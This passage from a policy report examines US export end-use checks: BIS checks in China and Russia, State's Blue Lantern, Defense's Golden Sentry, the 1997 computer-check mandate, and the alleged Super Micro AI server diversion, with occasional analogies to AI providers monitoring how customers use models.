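Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, replied in March 2026. BIS accepted four of the six recommendations. It agreed to train specialists and define how they should choose and document checks, to build a systematic process for targeting checks using red flags and trend reports, and to require supervisors to verify the follow-up before closing a file.

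BIS rejected a recommendation to study the cost of replacing manual searches with automated tools. Kessler called the study redundant because BIS was already working on such tools, subject to funding. The Inspector General accepted this and marked the recommendation as implemented, even though BIS had not said when it would get the money.

The other dispute remains open. The Inspector General wanted BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS answered that the number depends on each administration's priorities and on officers' access to sites, and that an arbitrary target would push officers to rush their visits. The Inspector General pointed out that BIS already sets yearly targets for the number of checks in its performance plan, and asked it to reconsider.

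BIS has reason to worry about quotas, because officers could meet them most easily by visiting cooperative companies near the embassy. But the Inspector General had asked for an estimate of need, which BIS could make without setting a quota for each officer. Without that estimate, Congress cannot tell whether 18 more officers would be too many or far too few.

The Inspector General and BIS also disagreed about how much the checks cover. The Inspector General calculated that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items each year and concluded that this gives no assurance that the checks reduce the threat. BIS objected, fairly, that most American exports fall outside its jurisdiction. A more useful denominator would be the controlled goods sold to places from which they might reach Russia, but neither side gave that figure.

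BIS also argued that the checks had proved effective because almost 20 percent of those related to Russia and Belarus were "non-favorable", a term it used for both unfavorable and unverified results. Only 5.6 percent of the checks were unfavorable, and 13.9 percent were unverified. The Inspector General's summary of the letter wrongly describes the whole 20 percent as unfavorable. BIS deserves some credit for the unverified checks, since it can be useful to learn that a buyer has no office at its stated address. Still, an officer who fails to complete a check often hasn't found out where the goods are.

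### Reports to Congress

In August 2025 Congress ordered the Commerce Department, through the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), to report annually on the most sensitive buyers to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The report must give the date, place and result of end-use checks related to these buyers, along with details of each license application. The department may leave out anything that could jeopardize an investigation. The first report was due by 19 August 2026, if Congress had provided the money for it.

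The public will not see the check results, because the law exempts from disclosure everything except the overall statistics on license applications. The law firm Akin Gump notes in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) that the committees could already request this information. They will now receive it without asking, and might use it to call hearings or press for changes to the lists.

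The reports will also cover only part of the program. The law applies only to buyers that are on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users and are located in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. It would not cover a trading company in Turkey or the United Arab Emirates that forwards microchips to Russia, even if BIS had put the company on the Entity List, because neither country is under such an embargo.

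## Inspections that need the host government's consent

An American export control officer has no right to enter a factory abroad. In the United States, BIS's special agents can ask a judge for a search warrant, but the warrant would have no legal force in Penang or Shenzhen. An officer there can enter only if the company agrees and, in some countries, only if the host government does too.

A check can fail even when the company has nothing to hide. According to BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), the officer may not find the company at its address, the host government may ignore or keep delaying the request, or the company may be unable to produce the goods or explain what happened to them. BIS rates all such checks unverified, as it did 94 of the 676 checks in the Inspector General's 2026 audit. The lack of a check also doesn't always mean that someone refused one. *The U.S.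 Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that BIS could not afford enough checks in countries through which American chips reach Russia.

### The 2004 arrangement with China

U.S. Commerce Department officers began visiting Chinese buyers after President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998, mostly to confirm that fast American computers were in civilian use. They completed the 100th check while Norman Mineta was commerce secretary, between July 2000 and January 2001, which works out to 40 or 50 a year. Mineta called this a good sign of cooperation, according to a department press release.

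American officials were more critical of China's past cooperation once they had a better agreement to announce. According to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), a US government news report, China had for years frustrated US teams trying to make end-use visits. In April 2004 the two countries' commerce ministries exchanged letters on the visits. *JCCT outcomes and signing descriptions* (2004), the American summary of that month's trade talks, describes an agreed procedure for visits and a way to consult about problems. Six months later Kenneth Juster, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said that the teams were meeting no resistance and had found no diversions. But the teams scheduled their visits with the Chinese government, so buyers probably had time to prepare.

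Both governments treated the visits as part of a trade bargain. Juster said that BIS could license exports more flexibly to countries that gave it access, but not where access was denied or too difficult. According to BIS (2006), the two ministries agreed in April 2006 that fully carrying out the arrangement was essential to high-technology trade.

China still restricted checks after the arrangement. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2022) quoted Nazak Nikakhtar, a former U.S. Commerce Department official, as saying that China's Ministry of Commerce routinely "constrained" them, sometimes by allowing only half a day for one. In half a day an officer could find a machine and read its serial number, but would have little time to go through the order books. By October 2022, China had allowed no checks for more than two years.

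### Two deadlines of 60 days

On 7 October 2022 Matthew Axelrod, then the assistant secretary for export enforcement, issued a memorandum setting consequences for such delays. When BIS requests a check, the host government has 60 days to allow it. If it does not, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the host government then keeps the check from being completed for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. As Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* points out, a company could therefore go from no restrictions to the start of the Entity List process in about four months. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60 days began immediately.

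The Unverified List makes trade with listed companies harder without stopping it. According to Edwards (2022), in *New BIS Policy Cracks Down on Uncooperative Foreign Governments*, a listed company must sign a statement giving its address, the end use and the end user, and promising not to use or pass on the goods in ways the regulations forbid. Exporters must also file an electronic record of every shipment of physical goods to the company. The Entity List is much harsher. A committee of several departments adds companies to it by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

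BIS also amended its regulations so that a company could be listed because of circumstances "outside of its own control". An honest manufacturer in Shenzhen could lose its American suppliers because a ministry in Beijing had not answered a request for a check. BIS argued that it cannot tell whether goods are being diverted when a government persistently prevents checks, and that this uncertainty is itself a risk. The rule also gives the manufacturer a strong reason to press its government to allow the check.

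The Unverified List does not show why BIS put a company on it. Akin Gump noted that BIS gave the same general reason for all 31 Chinese parties it added on a single day, so an American supplier could not tell whether a customer had disappeared from its registered address or the Chinese government had merely been unhelpful.

### What happened to access

The 31 parties included universities, research institutes and Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large maker of memory chips. The table shows how the Unverified List changed over the next 14 months. It draws on BIS's October rule, BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022), Ming Pao's *美商務部將27個中國實體從「未經驗證」清單中剔除* (2023) and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List* (2023).

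| Date | Chinese parties removed after BIS verified them | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 9 | 31 Chinese parties added |
| December 2022 | 26 | 1 Pakistani party removed, 9 Russian parties moved to the Entity List |
| August 2023 | 27 | 6 parties in other countries removed |
| December 2023 | 4 | – |

Matthew Axelrod told a House subcommittee that BIS had completed over 130 checks at Chinese companies in fiscal 2023, more than in any earlier year (*Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, 2023). He said it had also cleared a backlog of more than two years.

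BIS did not apply the second deadline strictly. At least ten of the Chinese parties removed from the list in August 2023 had been on it since October 2022, although their 60 days had run out in early December. BIS presumably waited because the Chinese ministry had started to schedule visits. In December 2022, BIS moved Yangtze Memory and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a maker of chipmaking machines, from the Unverified List to the Entity List, but for reasons unrelated to blocked checks, according to BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022).

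Axelrod said that the policy had led directly to the improvement. The end of China's Covid restrictions could also explain it, because the two years without checks fell almost entirely within the pandemic. The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) dates the improvement from the end of the lockdowns. But China kept most of its restrictions until 7 December 2022, and by then officers had probably made most of the checks that led to that month's 26 removals. Covid may explain why the checks stopped, but the threat better explains why they resumed that autumn.

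The nine companies that BIS removed from the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy complicate this account. BIS said it had verified them, although Axelrod told Congress that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before the change. BIS may have verified the nine without the usual visits, or China may have begun allowing checks shortly before the announcement. BIS had added seven of them to the list only in February 2022, so the listing alone may have been enough to get the ministry's attention.

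### Two readings of a refusal

A government may refuse a visit because the goods are missing or in a weapons plant. It may also refuse because it does not want foreign officials inspecting companies on its territory, or because a company fears that the inspectors will learn its production methods. An Ohio manufacturer would probably object if a Chinese official asked to inspect a machine it had bought from Shenzhen, even if it used the machine only to make garden furniture.

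A refused visit is evidence against a buyer only if the government refuses more often when the buyer is diverting goods. If 5 of every 100 Chinese buyers divert their goods and the ministry refuses all 100 visits, the refusals don't help identify the five. If it instead refuses visits to three of the five diverters and 19 of the 95 honest buyers, 3 of the 22 refused companies are diverters, or about 14 percent, compared with 5 percent of all buyers. A refusal is then a reason to look harder at a company, though most of the refused companies are still honest. China's refusals before October 2022 resembled the first case, since it allowed no visits.

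In 2023 Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said that 25 of 28 entities had come off the Unverified List after checks in late 2022 (Shepardson 2023, Reuters). This suggests that most of the companies BIS had previously been unable to check were not hiding anything an officer would have noticed. It is weaker evidence that nobody had diverted goods, because the ministry may have allowed the easiest checks first, and 60 days is long enough to bring a machine back from another site.

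The government's response to a compromise can also help distinguish the two readings. If it objects to foreign officials acting alone, it should accept a joint visit with its own inspectors. If a company is worried about revealing its production methods, it could cover the rest of the line so that the officer sees only the imported machine. A government's stated objection is harder to believe when it rejects every arrangement that would let an officer see the item. In 2004 China accepted visits once the two sides agreed on a procedure, which suggests its earlier objections were at least partly about who controlled the visits. The prospect of easier licensing probably helped too.

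The best evidence of diversion usually comes from sources such as shipping records, intelligence or a serial number on a captured weapon. A host government's refusal to allow a check cannot replace that evidence, but it can help BIS decide where to look. An AI company that asks customers how they use a model would have a similar problem, because a customer that declines to answer may be protecting a trade secret. If the customer's lawyers decline all such requests, the company can learn very little from the refusal about what the customer is doing.

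When BIS listed the nine Russian companies, it found "an unacceptable risk of diversion or misuse", as quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Places More Russian Companies on Entity List* (2022). It did not claim that the blocked checks proved diversion. The risk is a reasonable basis for stopping future sales, since BIS can decide that a buyer is unreliable without knowing that the buyer is dishonest. But the listing does not show where the goods already delivered have gone.

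### Buying access or ending the trade

In Russia the penalty ended trade but did not persuade the government to allow checks. By January 2024 BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Russia was at war and BIS was already refusing licenses for sensitive exports there, so Moscow had little to lose by blocking visits. China had far more American trade to protect, including supplies for chipmakers and universities, so it let the officers in.

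The exchange also gave the Chinese government something it could present as a success. When BIS removed the 33 parties in August 2023, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that the two countries could resolve concerns through "communication based on mutual respect", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Applauds US Decision to Drop Companies From Unverified List* (2023). Later that month, officials from the two countries met to exchange information on export enforcement, and the Americans explained how they expected checks to work. The threat might have achieved less if BIS had been slow to remove companies that passed their checks.

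Access that depends on a threat may last only as long as the threat is credible. In December 2022 Estevez welcomed the ministry's new openness but warned that it was not the first such change of attitude (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China*, 2022). American officials had praised China's cooperation in Mineta's time and again in 2004, and each time the difficulties returned or had never gone away.

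By 2026 China had less reason to fear the Entity List. In June, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported that the United States had added no one to the list since October 2025. Its sources said officials had delayed listing more than 100 companies that a government committee had already approved for listing, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Kevin Kurland, who had helped run the 2022 policy at Commerce, complained that trade policy was taking precedence over a national security tool. The sources said these companies had drawn attention for other reasons, such as supplying drones or reselling restricted chips, so the delay does not show that BIS had stopped punishing blocked checks. Still, a ministry that saw DeepSeek stay off the list might doubt that BIS would list a laser company in Ningbo over a blocked check.

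Beijing can also press Washington to reverse a listing by withholding cooperation on other issues. Axelrod testified that the United States had removed a Chinese forensic institute from the Entity List because the listing was preventing cooperation on fentanyl, the synthetic opioid, according to the South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis*. American officials thought the exchange worthwhile, but it taught Beijing that this tactic could work.

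Under its November 2026 rule on data centers, BIS requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It did not define toleration in the rule's summary, but a government that refused visits to its data centers would be an obvious candidate for these penalties. Malaysia and Singapore, unlike Russia in 2022, would have a lot of trade to lose.

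## How the State and Defense Departments monitor exported weapons

The State and Defense Departments have different rights of access when they monitor exported weapons. State's Blue Lantern program covers commercial sales, and the officials who make its inquiries need consent to enter a foreign company's premises, as Commerce's officers do. Defense's Golden Sentry program covers government-to-government transfers, and the recipient governments agree in advance to let American officials inspect the weapons for as long as they remain in service.

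### Blue Lantern, step by step

The State Department's Blue Lantern program began in 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It covers every export made under State's arms regulations, including technical data, services and brokering, under the federal rule reprinted in CustomsMobile. In fiscal 2021, State began checks on 281 of 19,125 export authorizations and requests, or only about 1.5 percent, according to a 2023 GAO report.

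To choose what to check, State's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls first compares the names on license applications with a watch list. Some parties on the list are restricted or banned, while others only need a closer look. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an American trade law firm that summarizes State's annual reports on the program, puts the list at about 295,000 names in fiscal 2025, up from about 241,000 a year earlier. The directorate made only 3,750 new entries that year, so most of the growth must have come from another source, perhaps bulk copying from other lists. Its analysts reviewed 173,514 possible name matches. They also look for unfamiliar companies, sensitive technology and odd shipping routes, and they take referrals from licensing officers and other agencies.

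Suppose an American company applies to sell 200 night-vision rifle scopes to Ghana's interior ministry through a dealer in Prague that State has never dealt with. The directorate would cable the American embassy in Prague with questions about the dealer, and might also cable the embassy in Accra to ask whether the ministry had ordered the scopes. Embassy staff make such inquiries by letter, and State recommends that they also visit, especially if the company is new. According to State's guidebook for the program, a visit can reveal things about a company's ownership, security and stock records that letters and phone calls miss.

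The embassy cables its findings to Washington, where the directorate decides the result. According to the National Law Review, a check is unfavorable when officials cannot verify the facts or when the facts do not match the application. The directorate can close a case as "no action" if the embassy could not finish the check for practical reasons that do not reflect on the buyer. It did so with four of 256 cases in fiscal 2021. State counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavorable, whereas Commerce would count it as unverified, so their unfavorable rates are not directly comparable.

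If the check on the Prague dealer was unfavorable, State could deny the license, return the application without a decision, or approve the sale with extra conditions. It could suspend or revoke a license it had already granted. It would also update the watch list and could refer the case to its compliance office or to law enforcement. Such referrals are uncommon. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, a trade newsletter, reports that State sent seven of the 67 unfavorable cases of fiscal 2022 to the compliance office. GAO collected data on how many possible violations the checks uncovered, but left the figures out of its public report because State considered them sensitive.

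State makes a much larger share of its checks before a sale than Commerce does. *Review of Department of State End-Use Monitoring in Ukraine* (2023), by the State Department's inspector general, reports 305 checks in fiscal 2022. Of these, 74 came before the license, 190 came after shipment, and 41 had elements of both. About 38 percent therefore involved checking the buyer before the license, compared with 3 percent of Commerce's checks in fiscal 2025. An early check can stop a bad sale but can't show what the buyer later does with the goods.

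In fiscal 2019 State began checking foreign defense companies that another foreign owner had acquired, because a company that was honest when it signed can later be sold. Officials examine the company's management and security controls. State had made about 50 of these checks by the time of GAO's report, and it does not include them in its totals.

### Blue Lantern's results since 2019

The table covers fiscal 2019 to 2025 except 2023. Many cases close in a later year than they began, so the number closed in a given year can exceed the number begun.

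| Fiscal year | Checks begun | Cases closed | Unfavorable | Unfavorable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 187 | 181 | 101 | 55.8% |
| 2020 | 272 | 181 | about 43 | 23.8% |
| 2021 | 281 | 256 | 77 | 30.1% |
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 67 | 29.6% |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 123 | 36.1% |
| 2025 | over 390 | over 350 | about 95 | 27% |

The 2019 figure is doubtful because the summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg gives the share of cases that went badly first as "more than 40 percent" and then as 101 of 181, which is about 56 percent. State also changed its method that year. It now counts only the license applications to which a check directly relates, because the old method could include irrelevant cases and make the results look better than they were. Totals from before 2019, such as the 585 cases closed in fiscal 2018, are therefore not comparable.

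The regional rates vary even more from year to year. In South and Central Asia, the unfavorable share rose from 16.7 percent in fiscal 2024 to 50 percent in fiscal 2025. But the region accounted for only 2 percent of the checks begun in 2024, or about six, so one unfavorable result could produce the 16.7 percent figure. Europe's rate fell from 41.4 percent to 22 percent over the same period. Like Commerce's figures, all these rates cover only cases that analysts picked as risky.

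The next table gives the reasons for unfavorable results in three of these years. An "unlicensed party" is a company that took part in the deal without appearing on the license. A dash means the firm's summary does not list the reason for that year.

| Reason | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 29 | 32 | 55 |
| Derogatory information or unreliable party | 47 | 27 | 29 |
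| Order or receipt not confirmed | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| Foreign party not shown to exist | – | 1 | 9 |
| Poor storage | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Unlicensed party | 11 | 22 | – |
| Unauthorized re-export or retransfer | 4 | 4 | – |
| Total reasons | 106 | 107 | 118 |
| Unfavorable cases | 77 | 123 | about 95 |

The number of reasons does not match the number of cases. The 2021 figures from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list 106 reasons for 77 cases, so State apparently counts some cases under more than one heading. The firm's 2024 figures list fewer reasons than cases, so the list must be incomplete. Dividing 55 refusals by 118 reasons would therefore not give a meaningful share. If State counted each refusal once per case, companies refused to cooperate in more than half of the unfavorable cases of 2025. Officials may have learned little about the weapons in those cases, as with a blocked check in China.

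State also uses "diversion" more narrowly than usual. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady* reports that the department documented no potential or actual diversion in fiscal 2022, but it also lists three unauthorized re-exports or retransfers, which most people would call diversion. The summaries for 2019 and 2021 likewise report no diversion but list five and four such transfers. Even if State counted all of these as diversion, they would be a small part of the unfavorable results.

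### Golden Sentry's inventories and seals

The Defense Department relies on military staff at American embassies, in what it calls security cooperation organizations, to monitor the weapons it has supplied. These staff also manage arms transfers and deal with the host country's armed forces, so they already visit its bases. For routine monitoring, they must check at least one American-supplied item every quarter in the course of their other duties. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes one visit on which officials saw American helicopters undergoing maintenance and then filled in a monitoring form. In another case, an official noticed markings on some vehicles that suggested the host country had given them to an unauthorized unit.

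Sensitive items such as night-vision devices get enhanced monitoring. Once a year, officials assess the security of the storage site and check the inventory by serial number. During one such check, officials found that some night-vision devices had gone missing. Missile containers carry seals, and one official told GAO that if he found a broken seal, he would examine the missile for signs of tampering. According to the National Law Review, enhanced monitoring also covers shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, drones and communications security equipment.

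The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which runs Golden Sentry, also visits countries to assess the embassy staff's monitoring and the host government's compliance. On these visits it found four possible violations, including storage problems and suspected transfers to unauthorized repair shops.

Golden Sentry can account for sensitive weapons much more thoroughly than Blue Lantern can. An annual inventory should reveal any listed launcher that is missing, whereas risk-based checks of one or two percent of licenses will overlook most such losses. But the inventory depends on access, and several embassy offices told GAO that fighting or host-government restrictions had kept them from storage sites despite the advance agreement.

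### Monitoring during the war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 strained both programs. American staff could not travel freely in the country, and unlike in some other wars, no American military force was there to protect them on visits. The Defense Department's inspector general estimated that by February 2023 the United States had supplied Ukraine with more than $1.8 billion worth of items that required enhanced monitoring.

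In 2022 the Defense Department changed its manual to let a partner in a hostile environment count the weapons itself and report the results. American officials would still inspect what they could reach. In 2024 GAO reported that the department had struggled to reach the sites for enhanced monitoring.

The State Department suspended its own checks in Ukraine from February to December 2022. For commercial sales, it asked the Ukrainian embassy in Washington to verify transactions. Its law enforcement bureau, which equips Ukraine's police and border guards, had 10,976 items due for checking in 2022. U.S. embassy staff inspected 24 percent of them in person that December and accounted for almost 3 percent by other means, including Ukrainian reports of items destroyed in the war. The bureau had not checked any of the 130,819 items it had delivered since the invasion, because its rules did not require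 a check until the following year.

Ukrainian officials sent photographs and completed forms, and American officials described the Ukrainians as forthcoming. By February 2023, State's bureaus had no credible evidence that anyone had misused the equipment they were responsible for, but the State Department's Office of Inspector General warned that the lack of normal inspections could make misuse harder to detect. Self-reports come from the government being inspected, and a wartime report of a lost vehicle looks the same whether a shell destroyed it or a soldier sold it. The inspector general found that the processes for reporting battlefield losses were ad hoc.

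American staff could have tested the self-reports by inspecting a sample of the same items in person. State's bureaus were trying new methods, such as scanners for Ukrainian units, but had no plans to formally evaluate them. The bureaus agreed to the inspector general's recommendations to evaluate the methods.

### What State did with reported violations

When monitoring reveals a possible breach by a foreign government, the State Department must investigate. American law distinguishes three types of breach: using weapons for an unauthorized purpose, transferring them to an unauthorized party, and failing to keep them secure. The department must tell Congress promptly about any substantial violation that may have occurred, and immediately about any unauthorized transfer that has occurred.

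In February 2025 the Defense Department's tracker contained 158 possible violations, most of them from 2019 to 2024. They vary in seriousness, since both a missing storeroom lock and a sale of weapons to militants can breach an agreement. Embassy staff reported many of them, but according to the tracker, recipient governments reported 15 and another 12 came to light through the press or social media. GAO found three other incidents that were missing from the tracker.

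State had closed 105 of the 158 cases and left 53 open. The department had known about 23 of the open cases for more than three years. Of the closed cases, the tracker recorded no finding for 43, an unclear finding for 30, and a clear finding for the other 32. Staff at one embassy heard nothing about their cases and assumed that State had found no violations.

GAO then asked about 12 incidents in detail, and State could document its findings or actions in only two. One closed case on the tracker involved an American anti-tank missile that an adversary had obtained. The tracker listed the missile's serial number, which could have helped identify who had received it, but the official in charge said he had not investigated. In another case, an official could not recall a report that a military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organization. While the 12 incidents were under investigation, US officials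 approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved. GAO chose the 12 to illustrate different kinds of incident, so they do not show how State handled the rest.

After one unauthorized transfer, the State Department paused security assistance to the country and moved millions of dollars elsewhere. It reported three violations to Congress between January 2019 and February 2025. Two involved vehicles that a hostile armed group was using, and State took 30 weeks to decide on the second and report it. Officials said they usually consider a report only after confirming a violation, although the law also covers substantial violations that "may have occurred".

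GAO blamed the lack of rules more than bad faith. State had set no required steps or deadlines for investigations, its staff manual made no office responsible for investigating, and officials searched old emails to answer the auditors' questions. State agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, which include writing such rules and recording findings.

GAO's review left out commercial sales, which Blue Lantern covers, so the 158 incidents include no weapons sold by American companies. Blue Lantern's annual totals do not fill the gap because they do not describe individual cases. In The Intercept (2025), John Lindsay-Poland, coordinator of the nonprofit Stop U.S. Arms to Mexico, argued that because of the omission, GAO's report covered only a small part of American arms exports. He also thought the problem was systemic, since the incidents spanned more than one administration.

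### Counting weapons and judging their use

Like Commerce's visits, both programs are better at finding an item than at determining what its holder has done with it. State's inspector general describes the department's checks as "focused on confirming that the designated end users have maintained control" of the equipment. In 2022 GAO concluded that the Defense Department had not designed its monitoring to identify use for an unauthorized purpose. GAO recommended evaluating whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance on that point. Two years later Defense officials said they were working with State on a study.

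If an air force bombed a village with an American jet and flew the jet back to its approved base, an inspector at the next inventory would still find a matching serial number and a secure hangar. The inspector might find that some bombs were missing, but an air force is supposed to use up its bombs, and the count would not show where they fell. Evidence of where they fell comes from journalists, witnesses and intelligence. In 2023 the State Department set up a separate process for reports that foreign forces may have harmed civilians with American weapons, which starts by determining whether an American weapon was involved.

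Even with good evidence of how a weapon was used, officials need a clear rule to judge that use against. Where a transfer agreement sets no limits of its own, the law confines recipients to purposes such as internal security and legitimate self-defense, which governments can interpret broadly. In one of GAO's cases, the Defense Department reported that a country might be using an American aircraft for unauthorized purposes. State decided that this was not a violation because the sales agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use, and it told the embassy to clarify the requirements. An AI provider could make the same mistake, since complete logs of a customer's use are of little help if the terms do not clearly state what the customer may not do.

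Blue Lantern also covers services such as military training and technical advice, which are even harder to monitor because there are no physical items to count. Officials can ask whether a foreign company is genuine and whether it ordered the training, but they cannot inspect what the trainees learned or whom they later taught. GAO found in 2023 that State could not readily identify violations involving services in its case records, and State agreed to improve how it records them.

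### Swiss and German visits

Some European governments also inspect weapons after delivery. Switzerland began its visits in response to the grenade case. Germany announced a trial two years later and made its first visit, to India, in 2017. Both countries require the buyer to consent to inspection as a condition of the exports they intend to check, much as the United States does in government-to-government transfers, so a buyer that later refuses a visit breaks a written promise.

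Each country makes only a few visits a year, so their coverage is closer to Blue Lantern's than to Golden Sentry's annual inventories. Germany focused its trial on small arms, which are easy to resell but carry serial numbers that an official can compare with the export records.

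## Checks on exported computers, from supercomputers to AI servers

The checks described so far cover either a sample of exports, which officials usually choose by risk, or weapons that a foreign government has agreed to have inspected. In 1997 the US Congress ordered the Commerce Department to check every fast computer that American companies sent to certain countries. That mandate is the closest physical precedent for monitoring AI, because a computer, like an AI model, looks the same from the outside whether it is doing harmless or dangerous work.

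### The mandate of 1997

In 1996 the Clinton administration stopped requiring licenses for most sales of high-performance computers to civilian buyers. Officials measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. For the 50 countries in Tier 3, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, an exporter needed a license to sell any buyer a computer above 7,000 MTOPS. The limit was 2,000 for a buyer involved in military or weapons work, so an exporter selling a computer between the two limits had to judge whether the buyer did such work.

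*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, describes a case in which this system failed. Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at a nuclear weapons center in the closed city of Sarov. After two years of negotiations, it agreed to move them to a commercial computing center in the same city.

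The other case involved a Sun Microsystems computer at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research facility run by China's army. One of Sun's Hong Kong distributors allegedly sold it to the institute in 1997 without a license. The American government discovered the sale during a review, and the computer was back in the United States that November. China did not yet allow post-shipment checks, so the reviewers must have relied on other evidence.

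Congress passed the mandate the same month in the annual defense act. The text, still printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the Commerce Department to conduct a post-shipment verification of each computer above 2,000 MTOPS that goes to a Tier 3 country. The department must also report the results to Congress every year and explain any check it did not make. A companion section required exporters to notify Commerce before such a sale and to apply for a license if another department objected within ten days.

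### What the first year of checks found

In September 1999 GAO reported on the mandate's first year. Commerce had checked 104 of the 390 computers exported, or 27 percent.

| Destination | Computers exported | Computers checked |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

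Outside China, Commerce checked about half of the computers. In China, it could not visit 105 computers because they had shipped before June 1998, when the two governments first agreed on visits. It could not visit another 82 because they shipped later without the Chinese end-user certificate that the agreement required. The United States was partly to blame for the missing certificates, because Commerce did not require exporters to obtain them until 1999.

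Commerce rated all 104 checks favorable, but it had left out a check on a distributor that had resold two computers to a military user, apparently in breach of American rules. Commerce classed that check as incomplete because it was still investigating. Counting those two computers as failures would give a failure rate of two in 106. Even that figure provides almost no information about China, which received nearly half of the computers.

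Commerce told its officers to record the computer's serial number, find out whether anyone had upgraded it, and judge whether the site's security seemed too strict for a commercial business. They also had to ask whether anyone could use the computer remotely and for what purpose. The question about remote use covered more than the machine's location, but officers had to rely largely on the owner's answer. GAO testified to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in May 2000 that the visits were important for detecting physical diversion but "do not verify computer end use".

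The advance notices probably stopped more doubtful sales than the visits did. From February 1998 to March 1999, exporters proposed 938 sales. Officials let 828 go ahead and required license applications for 101. Commerce approved 16 of the applications, denied six and returned 79 without a decision, which blocked the sale unless the exporter applied again. Nine of the applications involved buyers that had already received fast computers without a license under the old rules. Some exporters avoided the requirement by selling a computer just under 2,000 MTOPS instead.

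### How desktop computers overtook the threshold

Commerce warned GAO in 1999 that it would soon be impossible to visit every computer the law covered, because computers were becoming faster and cheaper. GAO pointed out that Commerce had no analysis to support this prediction. But by January 2002 Commerce had a backlog of about 700 checks, some of them on computers that were no longer advanced enough to be controlled.

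The law let the president raise the threshold for advance notices, and from 1999 the threshold for visits rose with it. It reached 6,500 MTOPS in February 2000 and 12,500 that August. In March 2001 it rose from 28,000 to 85,000, according to the text of the rule on vLex, a legal database. Commerce stopped requiring the notices on the same date, according to BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

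In 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the original threshold of 2,000. If Congress had kept that threshold, officers would have had to visit nearly every office in India or Israel that bought a new American PC.

The faster computers still had military uses. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a story that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a supercomputer of only 958 MTOPS. Buyers could also link several cheap computers to do the work of a restricted one. GAO criticized the government for raising the limits to match the computers that were widely available, without working out which military uses it still wanted to prevent. A law requiring checks on every AI model above a fixed level of capability would probably become unworkable in the same way, even if the older models remained dangerous.

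Congress never repealed the mandate. In May 2003 the House rejected a repeal, 217 to 207. Under eCFR's *High performance computers*, exporters must still report sales of the fastest computers to Tier 3 countries, including the serial numbers and the end user's name and address. The reporting threshold now uses a different measure of speed.

### The dummy servers

Servers for training AI models are again expensive enough, and few enough, for officials to consider tracking them individually. The Super Micro case shows how a buyer might defeat such checks. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker, in an indictment unsealed in federal court in Manhattan on 19 March 2026. They have not charged Super Micro itself, which says the three men deceived it.

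The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that, at the defendants' direction, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user. The servers contained Nvidia chips that exporters may not send to China without a license. The department says that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, and that servers worth at least $510 million went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

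The growing orders led Super Micro's compliance team to put holds on shipments and begin audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, an analysis of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted. Chang allegedly also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data center space for its servers.

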